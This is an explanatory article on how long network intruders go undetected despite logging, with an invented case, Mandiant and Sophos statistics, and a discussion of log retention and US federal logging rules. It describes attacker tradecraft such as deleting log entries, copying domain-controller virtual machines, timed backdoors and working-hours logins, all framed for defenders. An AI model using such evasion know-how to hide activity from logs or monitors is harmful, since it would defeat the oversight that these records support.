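# Intruder dwell time in computer networks despite security logging

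## What is dwell time, and what do security logs record?

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's first access to a computer network and the discovery of the intrusion. The organisation's own staff may discover the intrusion, an outsider such as the police may report it, or the intruder may reveal it with a ransom demand. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024), a report from Google's investigations firm Mandiant, defines dwell time as the time an attacker spends on a system "from compromise to detection". Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025.

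Intruders can remain on networks whose machines automatically record logins, programs and connections in logs. A log consists of time-stamped entries. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) explains that each entry holds information about one event on a computer, network device or service. Login attempts and software updates are both events, and most events are routine.

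An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or an account. It can leave the same kind of record, called an agent log, which contains its messages, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes its written reasoning. An automated monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads agent logs and flags suspicious activity.

### An invented intrusion

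An imaginary company makes pump parts and employs 300 people. In late February Ruth, a bookkeeper, follows a link in an email at home and types her work password into a fake login page. A few days later an intruder uses it. This is a common kind of break-in. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an analysis of 661 cases the security company handled in the year to October 2025, two thirds of the root causes were compromised identities, such as stolen or guessed passwords.

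The table follows the intruder from the theft of the password to the theft of the company's engineering drawings.

| When | What the intruder does | Entry left behind | System that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Collects Ruth's password on a fake page | Arrival of the email; nothing about the password | Mail server |
| 3 March, 02:14 | Logs in as Ruth from an unfamiliar laptop | Login record: time, account, network address, device, success | Cloud identity service, which checks passwords for the company's applications |
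| 3 March, 02:20 | Opens a remote session on Ruth's office computer and explores the network | Login record; process records: program started, account, command typed | Ruth's computer |
| 3 March, 02:55 | Connects from there to the file server | Login record; network record: source, destination, time, volume | File server; internal firewall |
| 6 March, 01:20 | Packs 40 gigabytes of drawings into one file, uploads it to the company's cloud storage and downloads it from outside | Process record for the packing program; network record of the upload; cloud records of the upload and download | File server; firewall; cloud storage provider |

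The intruder installs nothing, so the process records show only programs that the company's administrators might run on a normal working day. Security specialists call this living off the land. CrowdStrike (2026), a firm that sells security software, reported that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. In such cases there is no malicious file to find, so the defender has to notice something odd about the account, the hour or the direction of the traffic.

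*Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from eight other countries in 2024, lists such unusual events. They include a login at an unusual hour, a login from an unusual device, a machine that connects to internal machines it does not normally contact, and the export of a large volume of data. The invented intruder does all of these within three days. But the agencies add that any event on the list could be legitimate. Ruth, for example, might have bought a laptop and worked late on the accounts. The agencies therefore say that somebody has to investigate an event before calling it an attack.

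Logs can also help the intruder. The same agencies describe how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021, searches Windows security logs for successful logins so it can learn account names.

### Dwell time and the intervals near it

Nobody at the pump company notices anything until 24 March, when an administrator checks why the file server's disk is full and opens a 40-gigabyte file with a meaningless name. By 26 March the company has changed its passwords and closed the intruder's sessions. On 9 April it tells the customers whose drawings the intruder copied.

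The dwell time is 21 days, from 3 March to 24 March. The other intervals in the story have different lengths and meanings, but people who quote security statistics often confuse them.

The intruder took 41 minutes to get from the first login to the file server. CrowdStrike calls this breakout time, the period between first access and movement onto another system, and put the 2025 average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Breakout time depends mainly on the attacker's speed and is a poor guide to when the defenders will notice, since an intruder can break out in half an hour and then stay for a year. Mandiant also tracks the hand-off, the time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to a second group, which had a median of 22 seconds in 2025.

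Time to harm is the time from first access to the damage that the defender wants to prevent. Here that damage is the copying of the drawings, which happened just under three days in. Discovering the intruder on the fourth day would have made the dwell time far shorter without saving any of the drawings, although it would have denied the intruder another two weeks to do something else. In real cases, Sophos found that data theft came 78.83 hours after the start of an attack and only 1.87 hours before the attack was detected. A falling dwell time is therefore weaker evidence of falling damage than it looks. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* drew the same conclusion from Mandiant's figures for 2021.

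Time to contain runs until the defenders have shut the intruder out. For the pump company it is two days counted from discovery and 23 counted from first access, and published figures use both starting points. Vijayan (2015) reported that companies that found their own breaches took a median of 10 days from intrusion to detection and just over 14 from intrusion to containment. Mistaking the larger number for dwell time would overstate it by about four days. Recovery takes longer still. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, write that organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the previous edition of their guide in 2012, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

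Notification delay is the time between discovering an intrusion and telling the affected party. The company told its customers 16 days after discovery. They learned of the theft 34 days after it happened, and only part of that time was dwell time.

### From an event to a stopped intruder

A log entry does nothing to an intruder by itself. Five things have to happen before it leads to an intruder's removal.

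1. **A system records the event.** Many entries depend on settings. Ruth's computer stores the commands that the intruder typed only if an administrator has turned on that level of detail.
2. **The organisation keeps the record.** The retention period is how long it does so before deletion. Because some intruders delete the logs on machines they control, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise copying entries promptly to a separate central store.
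3. **A detection rule or model raises an alert.** An alert is a notice that logged activity looks suspicious. Often the software that raises it compares new entries with a baseline of normal behaviour, and for that it needs the entries soon after the event.
4. **A person or program triages the alert.** Triage is the first check, which decides whether to dismiss the alert or investigate it.
5. **Somebody acts.** They lock the account, cut the machine off from the network, or start a wider investigation.

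Suppose the pump company has recorded and kept everything in the table. It has no rule for logins from new devices, so nobody is alerted to the 02:14 entry on 3 March in the identity service's log. It does have a rule for large uploads, which the agencies recommend as a default, and the firewall raises an alert on 6 March. The technician who opens the alert the next morning mistakes the upload for a backup and closes the alert. The first failure was in detection and the second was in triage, so better record-keeping would not have prevented them.

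Adding a rule for new devices creates work, because somebody has to check every alert to find any caused by an intruder. The amount of work depends on the rule's false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that wrongly trigger an alert. If staff log in 2,000 times a day and the rule misfires on 1 per cent of those logins, it produces 20 false alerts a day.

Logging covers only recording events and keeping the records. In their guide for NIST, Scarfone and Souppaya define log management as generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data, and put "making use of log data" outside the guide's scope. An organisation could therefore follow good logging advice fully and still have nobody reading the logs. The blog post *The Blue Team Myth* (2015) pointed to breaches that the victims had missed but that consultants found evidence of once the victims called them in.

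Larger organisations divide the later work between software and people. Endpoint detection and response is software on individual computers that records behaviour, raises alerts and can isolate a machine from the network. It would have recorded the commands on Ruth's computer in detail, but it cannot run on many of the firewalls, routers and other devices that connect a network to the internet. A security operations centre is the team that monitors and investigates alerts. Some organisations staff their own, and others pay a provider. Nelson and colleagues note that a provider may spot an attack sooner because it can compare events across many customers.

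Incident response is the investigation and containment of a suspected intrusion. Many organisations hire an outside firm for it, such as Mandiant or Sophos. The dwell times these two firms publish come from the cases they handled.

### How investigators date the start and the end

Nobody at the pump company recognised the login of 3 March as an intrusion at the time, so the investigators it hires have to work out the date afterwards. They start with the 40-gigabyte file, which was created on 6 March, and work backwards. A process record shows that Ruth's account ran the packing program, and the server's login records show that the account was connected from her office computer from 02:55 on 3 March. In the identity service's log, they find a login from the unfamiliar laptop at 02:14. They find no earlier activity from the same laptop or network address, so they settle on 3 March.

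Each stage of that search relies on log entries that may no longer exist. Suppose instead that the company deletes its logs after 14 days. On 24 March, all log entries from before 10 March are missing, and the oldest trace left is the file on the server. The investigators would date the first access to 6 March and report a dwell time of 18 days, which is three days too short.

The error has a direction. Let t₀ be the true moment of first access, t₁ the earliest surviving trace and t_d the discovery. The intruder must have been inside by the time they left a trace, so t₀ ≤ t₁, and it follows that

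t_d − t₁ ≤ t_d − t₀.

Measured dwell time is a lower bound on the true dwell time, and investigators often report the latest possible start date. SecurityWeek's definition allows for this by counting from the "assumed" initial intrusion. The gap can be large. Mandiant found that intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, lasted 393 days on average, while a standard log retention period is 90 days.

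The bound holds only if the earliest trace is genuine and belongs to the intruder. Some intruders change the times stored on files, which can make a file look older than it is. Investigators can also mistake a late login by the real Ruth for the intruder's and set the start date too early. If one group has handed its access to another, they may count only from the second group's arrival, which leads to the usual underestimate of dwell time.

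Stolen passwords cause a separate difficulty. Sophos' responders often lack some or all of the logs for the systems in an attack, and in 42 per cent of cases they could establish only that the intruder had used compromised credentials, with no sign of how or when the theft took place. The theft may have happened long before. That does not lengthen the dwell time, which starts when the intruder uses the password to get in, but it does mean that the investigators have no earlier event to check their date against. Sophos resolved unclear cases with the people who had led them and left out those that stayed unclear. For a chart of the hours at which attacks begin, it could find definite start times for 321 cases over 34 months, although the last 12 of those months alone supplied the 661 cases in its main analysis. (The two counts do not cover quite the same kinds of attack.)

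The end of dwell time is easier to date, because somebody usually remembers the day or has an email about it, but which event should count remains open. The technician dismissed the firewall's alert of 6 March, and nobody knew about the intruder until 24 March. The alert was technically a detection, however, so a company that wanted a flattering figure could claim a dwell time of three days.

Discovery by an outsider raises a similar problem. Suppose the police had found the drawings on a seized computer on 10 March and telephoned the company on 24 March. If discovery by anyone ends dwell time, the dwell time was seven days, followed by a notification delay of 14 days. Mandiant's 2016 report, as quoted in *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016), counts the days until the organisation discovered the breach or was notified of it, which gives a dwell time of 21 days.

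## How long do intruders stay undetected, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Mandiant has a median dwell time for every year since 2011. In each year's data, half of the intruders stayed for less time than the median and half for longer. The table takes its figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Separate medians for intrusions discovered by staff and those reported by outsiders start in 2015, and the "outsiders" include attackers who reveal themselves with a ransom demand.

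| Year | Median, all intrusions (days) | Median when staff found the intruder | Median when an outsider told the victim | Share that staff found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
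| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

In Mandiant's figures, the median time intruders stayed undetected fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023, and it has risen slightly since. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) compared the latest figure with the 146 days of 2015 and described a significant drop over the decade, which is the usual reading. The drop is so large that some of it is almost certainly real, but it is harder to say how much, because the figure also depends on which intrusions are discovered and which of those reach Mandiant.

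### Who discovered the intruder

Mandiant sorts intrusions by who discovered them. In 2025 the victim's staff or security software found 52 per cent, an outside body such as the police or a security company reported 34 per cent, and the attacker announced the other 14 per cent. The share found by victims was 37 per cent in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 43 per cent in 2024. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets the latest rise as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their networks.

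Over the longer series, changes in the share of intrusions that staff discover themselves explain little of the fall in how long intruders stay undetected. Since 2015 that share has moved between 37 and 62 per cent without a consistent trend. It was 62 per cent in 2017, when the median stay was 101 days, and 59 per cent in both 2018 and 2020. Over the same decade, the overall median fell by about 90 per cent, while the staff share went from 47 to 52 per cent. Stays became shorter whoever discovered the intrusion, falling from 56 days to 9 when staff did and from 320 to 25 when an outsider did.

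The median dwell time for intrusions that victims learn about from outsiders needs careful interpretation. It fell from 320 days to 107 in a single year, then rose to 186. Mandiant calls its latest rise, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, significant (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026), but the medians for the two groups it combines barely changed. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 2024 medians of 26 days for intrusions that an outside body reported and 5 days for those that the attacker announced. The 2025 medians are 26 and 7 days.

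About three in ten of the outsiders' notices in 2025 came from attackers. The median was 7 days for those intrusions and 26 days for the ones other outsiders reported, so the combined median can be 25 only if almost no attacker announced an intrusion between its eighth day and its twenty-fifth. That could have happened, because attackers who encrypt files usually make themselves known within days, while those who only steal data may wait for weeks. In 2025, for example, one group broke into companies' Oracle business software in August and sent its extortion emails in September. Alternatively, Mandiant may have calculated the 2025 figure differently from the earlier ones. Under either explanation, intrusions that the police or a security company reported had lasted about as long in 2025 as in 2024.

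### The spread of stays

Although the median is 14 days, few intruders stay for about two weeks. Mandiant also sorts intrusions into bands by length, and these are the results for five of the years.

| Year | Up to a week | 8 to 30 days | 31 days to 6 months | 6 months to a year | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| 2020 | 35.3% | 17.2% | 26.7% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
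| 2022 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 17.6% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 41.5% | 20.1% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% |

Between 2018 and 2025, the share of intrusions discovered within a week nearly tripled, and the share that lasted more than six months fell from 32 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

Many of the long stays involve espionage or North Korean IT workers, each of which had a median of 122 days in 2025. Spies try to keep their access, and Mandiant describes them using tools already on the victim's systems, imitating legitimate software and deleting their traces. An Iranian espionage group that Mandiant calls UNC1549 kept its access to organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for months to about two years before anyone discovered it.

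The North Korean workers counted among these intrusions are an unusual kind of intruder. They get remote jobs under false or stolen identities and earn money for the government in Pyongyang. Several of them went unnoticed for more than a year. The employer gives such a worker a laptop and an account, so the login records look like those of any other employee. In these cases, dwell time is how long the company takes to learn whom it has hired. That is reasonable to measure, but a detection rule for unusual logins might do little to shorten it.

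### Ransomware and other intrusions

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. It accounted for 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and the median stay in those cases was nine days. None of the ransomware intrusions lasted more than a year, while 7 per cent of the others did.

This is mostly because ransomware attackers reveal themselves. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, and the median dwell time in those cases was five days. Dwell time in such cases measures how long the attacker needed to finish the attack. A short one is no credit to the victim's security team, which discovered nothing before the harm was done. If a company's defences improved enough to slow such an attacker without catching him, the company would report a longer dwell time.

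Victims' staff found 41 per cent of the ransomware intrusions, up from 30 per cent in 2024. These intrusions had lasted a median of 12 days, more than twice as long as those that attackers announced. A likely explanation is selection, because quick attackers encrypt the files before anyone notices them, which leaves the slower ones for staff to find.

These breakdowns come from fewer intrusions than the report's 500,000 hours of investigation might suggest. A total of 412 intrusions, 54 of them ransomware, reproduces every percentage in the 2025 breakdown by length, both for the two groups and for all cases together, though a multiple of those numbers would also fit. If those are the actual numbers, attackers announced 24 of the ransomware intrusions, staff found 22 and outside bodies reported 8, so the published median of eight days for the last group comes from eight cases.

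Some of these stays may also look too short because one criminal group broke in and then handed access to another. This happened in 30 per cent of the ransomware cases with a known way in. In its discussion of malware, Mandiant notes that its ransomware data leave out what the first group did. If its dwell times do too, they omit the time that group spent in the network. The omission would be small when the hand-off takes seconds, but it could be weeks when an access broker takes that long to find a buyer.

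### How the mix of cases moves the median

Because ransomware cases end sooner than others, the overall median can fall even if nobody detects intrusions faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that ransomware intrusions are discovered evenly over days 1 to 10 and all others evenly over days 1 to 60. The median stay is then about 5 days for ransomware and about 30 for the rest. Even if neither figure changes from one year to the next, the overall median falls when ransomware makes up a larger share of cases.

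In the first year, ransomware makes up 20 per cent of cases. All of the ransomware cases and a sixth of the others surface by day 10, which is 33 per cent of the total. The remaining cases surface at a steady rate, and the total reaches 50 per cent at day 22.5. The next year, ransomware makes up 40 per cent of cases. All of the ransomware cases and a sixth of the others again surface by day 10, which is now 50 per cent of the total. The median has therefore dropped from 22.5 days to 10.

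For any ransomware share r up to 40 per cent, the median m is the day on which the surfaced cases add up to one half:

r + (1 − r) × m/60 = 1/2, so m = 60 × (1/2 − r) / (1 − r).

| Ransomware share | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| 18% | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| 23% | 21.0 | 24.3 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The mean stay falls from 25 days to 20, a much smaller drop than the median's. The median is sensitive here because, if many stays are short, the middle value can be one of them.

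Mandiant has pointed to this effect, noting in its report on 2023 that ransomware had grown from 18 to 23 per cent of its cases and that this had probably helped to shorten the median, which fell that year from 16 days to 10. In the invented example, the same growth in ransomware cuts the median by a tenth, from 23.4 days to 21.0, whereas the real median fell by more than a third. Mandiant's explanation is therefore plausible for part of the fall, but the example gives no reason to think it accounts for all of it.

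The 2025 figures allow a more direct test. Raising ransomware from 13 per cent of the total back to 23 per cent, while keeping dwell times for ransomware and other cases as Mandiant found them, would increase the share of intrusions discovered within a week from 41.5 to 42.3 per cent and the share discovered within 30 days from 61.6 to about 63.5 per cent. The median would fall by a day at most. The effect is weaker than in the example because the two groups' dwell times overlap far more in practice. About 22 per cent of the ransomware intrusions lasted longer than a month, and 40 per cent of the others were over within a week.

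A change in the share of espionage cases could have moved the median more, because espionage intrusions had a median of 122 days in 2025. If Mandiant had once investigated only espionage and then moved to its 2025 mix of cases, with each kind of intrusion lasting as long as it does today, the overall median would have fallen from 122 days to 14. It could not have fallen from 416 days, or even from 146. Mandiant's median was above 122 days in every year up to 2015, so a change of mix cannot explain the part of the fall above that level. From 2016 onwards the medians are all below 122 days, and they do not by themselves rule out a change of mix as the explanation.

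### Did stays get longer in 2025?

Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise from 11 days to 14. Kutscher writes that it probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, especially at evading defences. The full report attributes it to the number of cases in which intruders wanted long-term access, mainly spies and North Korean workers. If Kutscher is right, a given kind of intruder now stays longer than before, whereas if the full report is right, intruders may be no better at hiding and Mandiant's cases simply include more who want long-term access. Comparing the espionage median for 2024 with the 2025 figure of 122 days would show which explanation is right.

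Some evidence supports the explanation that the mix of intruders changed. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the hacking groups Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations, up from 8 per cent, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. These are shares of groups, not intrusions, so they are only a rough guide. The lengths of stay also fit this explanation. Stays of one to six months, the range that contains 122 days, grew from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent of cases, while stays of more than six months became slightly rarer.

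A third possibility is that little changed. When the 412 intrusions are sorted by length, the median is at about the 206th. If they were a random sample from a larger population, chance would move that position by up to about 20 places either way in 95 samples out of 100 (1.96 × √412 / 2). The bands imply about five intrusions for each day of length between 8 and 14 days, and about three for each day from there to 30, so 20 places either way correspond to a range from roughly 10 days to 21. The 2024 median of 11 days falls inside that range and has its own margin of error.

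If about 15 victims of short intrusions had called another firm, and as many victims of long ones had called Mandiant instead, the reported median would have risen from 11 days to 14.

The true margin is probably wider, because the intrusions are not independent. A single campaign can add a batch of similar cases to one year's figures. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025, GOLDVEIN.JAVA, turned up in 3.2 per cent of the investigations, or about 13 of 412. Those victims all ran the same Oracle software and were hit by the same extortion campaign.

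The regional medians moved in different directions, which also suggests caution. The median rose by two days to 12 in the Americas and fell by seven days to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although the global figure rose that year. In Japan and Asia-Pacific it was 15. The published percentages fit 292 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 53 in Japan and Asia-Pacific. A seven-day fall across 67 cases is weak evidence of a trend. The global median largely reflects the Americas, where about seven in ten of the intrusions occurred.

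### Intrusions that never enter the series

All of these figures describe organisations that hired Mandiant after a targeted attack, and those organisations are not a cross-section of the economy. In 2025, 17 per cent were technology firms, 14.6 per cent were financial firms, and 13.3 per cent were business and professional services firms. Chapman (2026) summarises four security firms' annual reports in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* and points out that each firm writes from its own client work, and that its trends may not match what another organisation or industry experiences.

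Whether a company hires an outside firm also depends partly on how long the intruder stayed. If the pump company's technician had understood the firewall's alert on 6 March, he could have locked Ruth's account that morning and nobody would have paid for an investigation. Intrusions caught this quickly are probably common, and their absence from the series makes the typical stay look longer than it is. On the other hand, an intruder whom nobody has discovered has no recorded dwell time, and neither does one who copied what he wanted and left before anybody looked. Their absence makes the typical stay look shorter. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and neither can be measured from a firm's client list.

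The missing long stays also distort the figures over time, because Mandiant assigns an intrusion to the year in which it investigated the case. A spy who entered a network in 2023 and stays until 2028 will appear in the 2028 figures, if at all, and his absence from the earlier figures makes dwell times in those years look shorter.

Whether this distorts the trend depends on how the number of intrusions changes. Suppose that half of all intruders stay for ten days and half for three years, and that 100 of each kind break in every year. Each year investigators find 100 short stays and 100 long ones that began three years earlier, which matches the true proportions. Now suppose that break-ins double over three years, to 200 of each kind a year. In the third year investigators find 200 short stays but only 100 long ones, because those began before the increase. Long stays are then a third of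 the cases found, although they are still half of the new break-ins. The median stay among the cases found is ten days, even though detection has not improved.

The same improvement could appear if defenders became worse at detecting intruders. If the most careful spies learned to avoid discovery altogether, they would drop out of the data, the share of stays over a year would shrink, and the median would fall. That share fell from 19 per cent of cases in 2018 to 6 per cent in 2025, which fits this explanation as well as it fits earlier detection. Telling the two apart would take evidence from outside Mandiant's figures, for example from investigators who search a random sample of networks for intruders nobody suspects.

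### Why other firms report different numbers

Other security firms have different clients, and their figures can differ from Mandiant's by a factor of four or more. The intervals Sophos measured up to detection add up to about three and a half days, compared with Mandiant's 14. The two firms' data cover overlapping years, so timing explains little of the gap.

Differences between the companies' clients explain more of the gap between Sophos' and Mandiant's figures. The 661 cases in Sophos (2026) include both emergencies it took on as an incident responder and attacks on customers who were already paying it to monitor their systems through its managed detection and response service. Intruders are less likely to stay long on a network that professionals already monitor. Sophos' intervals also describe attacks that involved data theft, which may well trigger an alert when files start to leave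 the network. Mandiant found data theft in only 40 per cent of its investigations, so its median includes many intrusions without that signal.

Firms' figures already differed in 2015. For companies that found their own breaches that year, Vijayan gives a median dwell time of 10 days, compared with 56 days in Mandiant's cases. Comparing one firm's figure with another's from a different year therefore can't show whether detection improved or worsened.

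The choice between mean and median affects dwell-time figures at least as much as the choice of clients. If every stay in Mandiant's 2025 data had been as short as its band allows (zero days for those under a week, 8 days for the next band, 31 for the one after that, and so on), the mean would still be about 45 days, more than three times the median. The real mean must be higher. Over half of those 45 days come from the 6 per cent of intrusions that lasted longer than a year. A firm that published means could therefore report a dwell time several times Mandiant's from the same cases. Mandiant's 393-day figure for intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware is a mean, and a few very long stays may have raised it well above the typical case, so it is not directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage.

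## How complete are the logs, and are they kept long enough?

An organisation can log a great deal and still have no record of how an intruder got in. Some devices on its network record little or don't send their logs anywhere. The organisation also deletes the logs it does collect after a retention period, and the longest intrusions last longer than that.

### Devices that record little

Endpoint detection and response usually cannot run on routers, firewalls or the VPN appliances that let staff connect to the office network from outside, because manufacturers sell these devices as closed products. A virtualisation host is a physical machine that uses a control program called a hypervisor to run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate server. Mandiant explains that hypervisors often run proprietary operating systems that are incompatible with standard detection software.

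These devices keep some logs of their own but have little storage, and an organisation that depends on its firewall cannot easily take it out of service for examination. Some intruders keep their malware only in the device's memory, so a routine restart can destroy the evidence.

Part of the gap comes from how organisations manage these devices. Google's investigators Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) write in *Another BRICKSTORM* that organisations often have poor inventories of their appliances, do not monitor them and leave them out of central logging. A router that cannot run detection software can usually still send its logs to a central store, if someone knows it exists. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise organisations to start with an inventory, and to look for appliances that should have been retired years ago and equipment left over from sales trials.

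### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

The 393-day average comes from intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a system. Yoder and colleagues attribute its use to UNC5221, a group they suspect of links to China, and to closely related groups. From March 2025 Mandiant investigated these intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms, among others.

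The intruders appear to have first taken over a device at the edge of the network, in at least one case through a flaw for which no fix existed. They installed BRICKSTORM there and probably used malware on the device to capture passwords. They then used a valid password to get into vCenter, which manages an organisation's VMware virtual machines. In at least two cases they used vCenter to copy important virtual machines such as domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts and scrambled passwords of everyone on the network. A domain controller usually has security software installed, but the software runs only while the machine is switched on. The intruders never switched on the copy, so they could open its disk as a set of files and take the password database without the software running.

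Yoder and colleagues reproduce the log entries from one such copy. vCenter recorded that the copying started at 03:37 on 1 April 2025 and finished at 03:42, and that the copy was deleted at 04:05. The operation produced five entries, some of which name the copied machine. An organisation that sent these entries to a central store could have set an alert for whenever anyone copied a domain controller.

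The beginning of the intrusions was harder to reconstruct because in many cases the intruders had stayed longer than the victim kept its logs, and the traces of the first break-in no longer existed. In several cases the intruders had also removed BRICKSTORM from the victim's systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. After one victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed a new copy on its vCenter server, with a timer that prevented it from making outgoing connections until a date months away.

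Investigators can establish a stay of more than a year because some evidence outlasts a 90-day log. Examples include backups and the User Access Log, a Windows record of connections to a server, which often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. Like other measured dwell times, though, the 393-day average is probably too low.

### Volt Typhoon's ordinary-looking entries

The Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon, which has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, also tends to enter through routers, VPN appliances and firewalls. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners, reports that the American agencies saw indications that the group had kept its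 access to some victims for at least five years. This was the extreme in their investigations, not a typical stay. The agencies believe the group wants to be in position to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, which would explain why it can wait so long.

After breaking in, the group usually connects through the victim's own VPN, as an employee would. It relies on valid accounts and tools already on the network, and rarely runs malware. In some cases it may have used stolen passwords only during working hours so as not to trigger alerts. The pump company's intruder logged in at 02:14 from an unfamiliar laptop, which a simple rule could catch. A login at ten in the morning through the company VPN is much harder for such a rule to catch, although the identity service records both equally well.

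The group also deletes selected entries from Windows and system logs. Mandiant recommends an alert when logs stop unexpectedly, but an intruder who removes a few entries and leaves logging on would not set it off. A central copy would still hold the deleted entries.

Some of the group's activity does look unusual. To steal passwords, it uses Windows' own administrative tools to take a snapshot of a domain controller's disk and copy the password database from the snapshot. Process records would contain those commands if the victim had turned on that level of detail. Records from edge devices can also help. In one compromise, CISA and its partners found signs of the likely break-in when they examined a firewall's crash logs.

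### How much of a stay the logs cover

Suppose an organisation keeps each log entry for R days and discovers an intruder after a dwell time of D days. On the day of discovery its oldest entry is R days old, so the entries from the first D − R days of the intrusion are gone. If R is at least as long as D, nothing is missing. The number of days lost is therefore

max(0, D − R).

The table applies this to Mandiant's median dwell time for all intrusions in 2025, its median for espionage, the BRICKSTORM average and a five-year stay like Volt Typhoon's.

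| Dwell time (days) | Lost with 90-day retention | Lost with 6 months | Lost with 12 months | Lost with 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 122 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 393 | 303 | 210 | 28 | 0 |
| 1,826 (five years) | 1,736 | 1,643 | 1,461 | 913 |

Keeping logs for 90 days is enough for most intrusions, since about six in ten of Mandiant's 2025 cases were over within a month. For the longest ones, a short retention period removes the most useful entries, those that record the break-in, because the oldest are deleted first. Without them, investigators who cannot find the entry point cannot be sure they have closed it. Mandiant adds that a victim who cannot prove what the intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than occurred.

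The figures in the 393-day row are minimums, because 393 is an average of many stays. If half the intruders stayed 100 days and half stayed 686, the average would still be 393. With 12 months of logs, victims of the shorter stays would lose no logs, and victims of the longer stays would lose 321 days each. The average loss would be about 160 days, whereas subtracting 365 from 393 gives only 28.

Keeping logs longer also makes a search more likely to cover an intruder's activity. Volt Typhoon shows little activity between password thefts, and in one compromise it probably copied the password databases of three domain controllers in four years. If such thefts were evenly spaced, about 16 months apart, a search at a random time would have an 18 per cent chance of covering one with 90 days of logs and a 75 per cent chance with 12 months. With 30 months of logs, it would be certain to cover at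 least one.

### What the US government required, and what agencies managed

The US government tried to close both gaps. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (M-21-31). It was a response to the SolarWinds intrusions, in which spies reached several federal agencies through a software update. OMB told agencies which events to log and required them to forward the entries to central systems in near real time and to investigate promptly whenever logging stopped unexpectedly.

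The retention period was generous. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told its federal customers to keep the required logs for 30 months, with 12 months in storage that staff can search instantly and 18 in slower storage. However, agencies had to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023).

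OMB divided the work into tiers with deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 23 large civilian agencies as the last deadline arrived and published the count in *Cybersecurity* (2023).

| Tier | What an agency had to meet | Deadline | Agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top-priority requirements unmet or partly met | – | 17 |
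| 1 | Top-priority requirements | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2 | Top and intermediate priorities | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3 | All requirements | August 2023 | 3 |

Only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had reached tier 3. Officials at two of the three credited work their agencies had begun before the memorandum.

The count makes the shortfall look worse than it was, because an agency reached a tier only when all its systems did. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98 per cent of the tier 1 requirements but was still at tier 0. The tiers therefore don't measure how much logging each agency did. The same agencies did better with endpoint detection and response, which 16 of the 23 reported having on at least 80 per cent of their computers.

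GAO recommended that 19 agencies finish the work. In May 2026 it still listed all 19 recommendations as open because none of the agencies had supplied enough evidence to close them, so some agencies may have made progress that GAO has not confirmed.

### The cost of keeping everything

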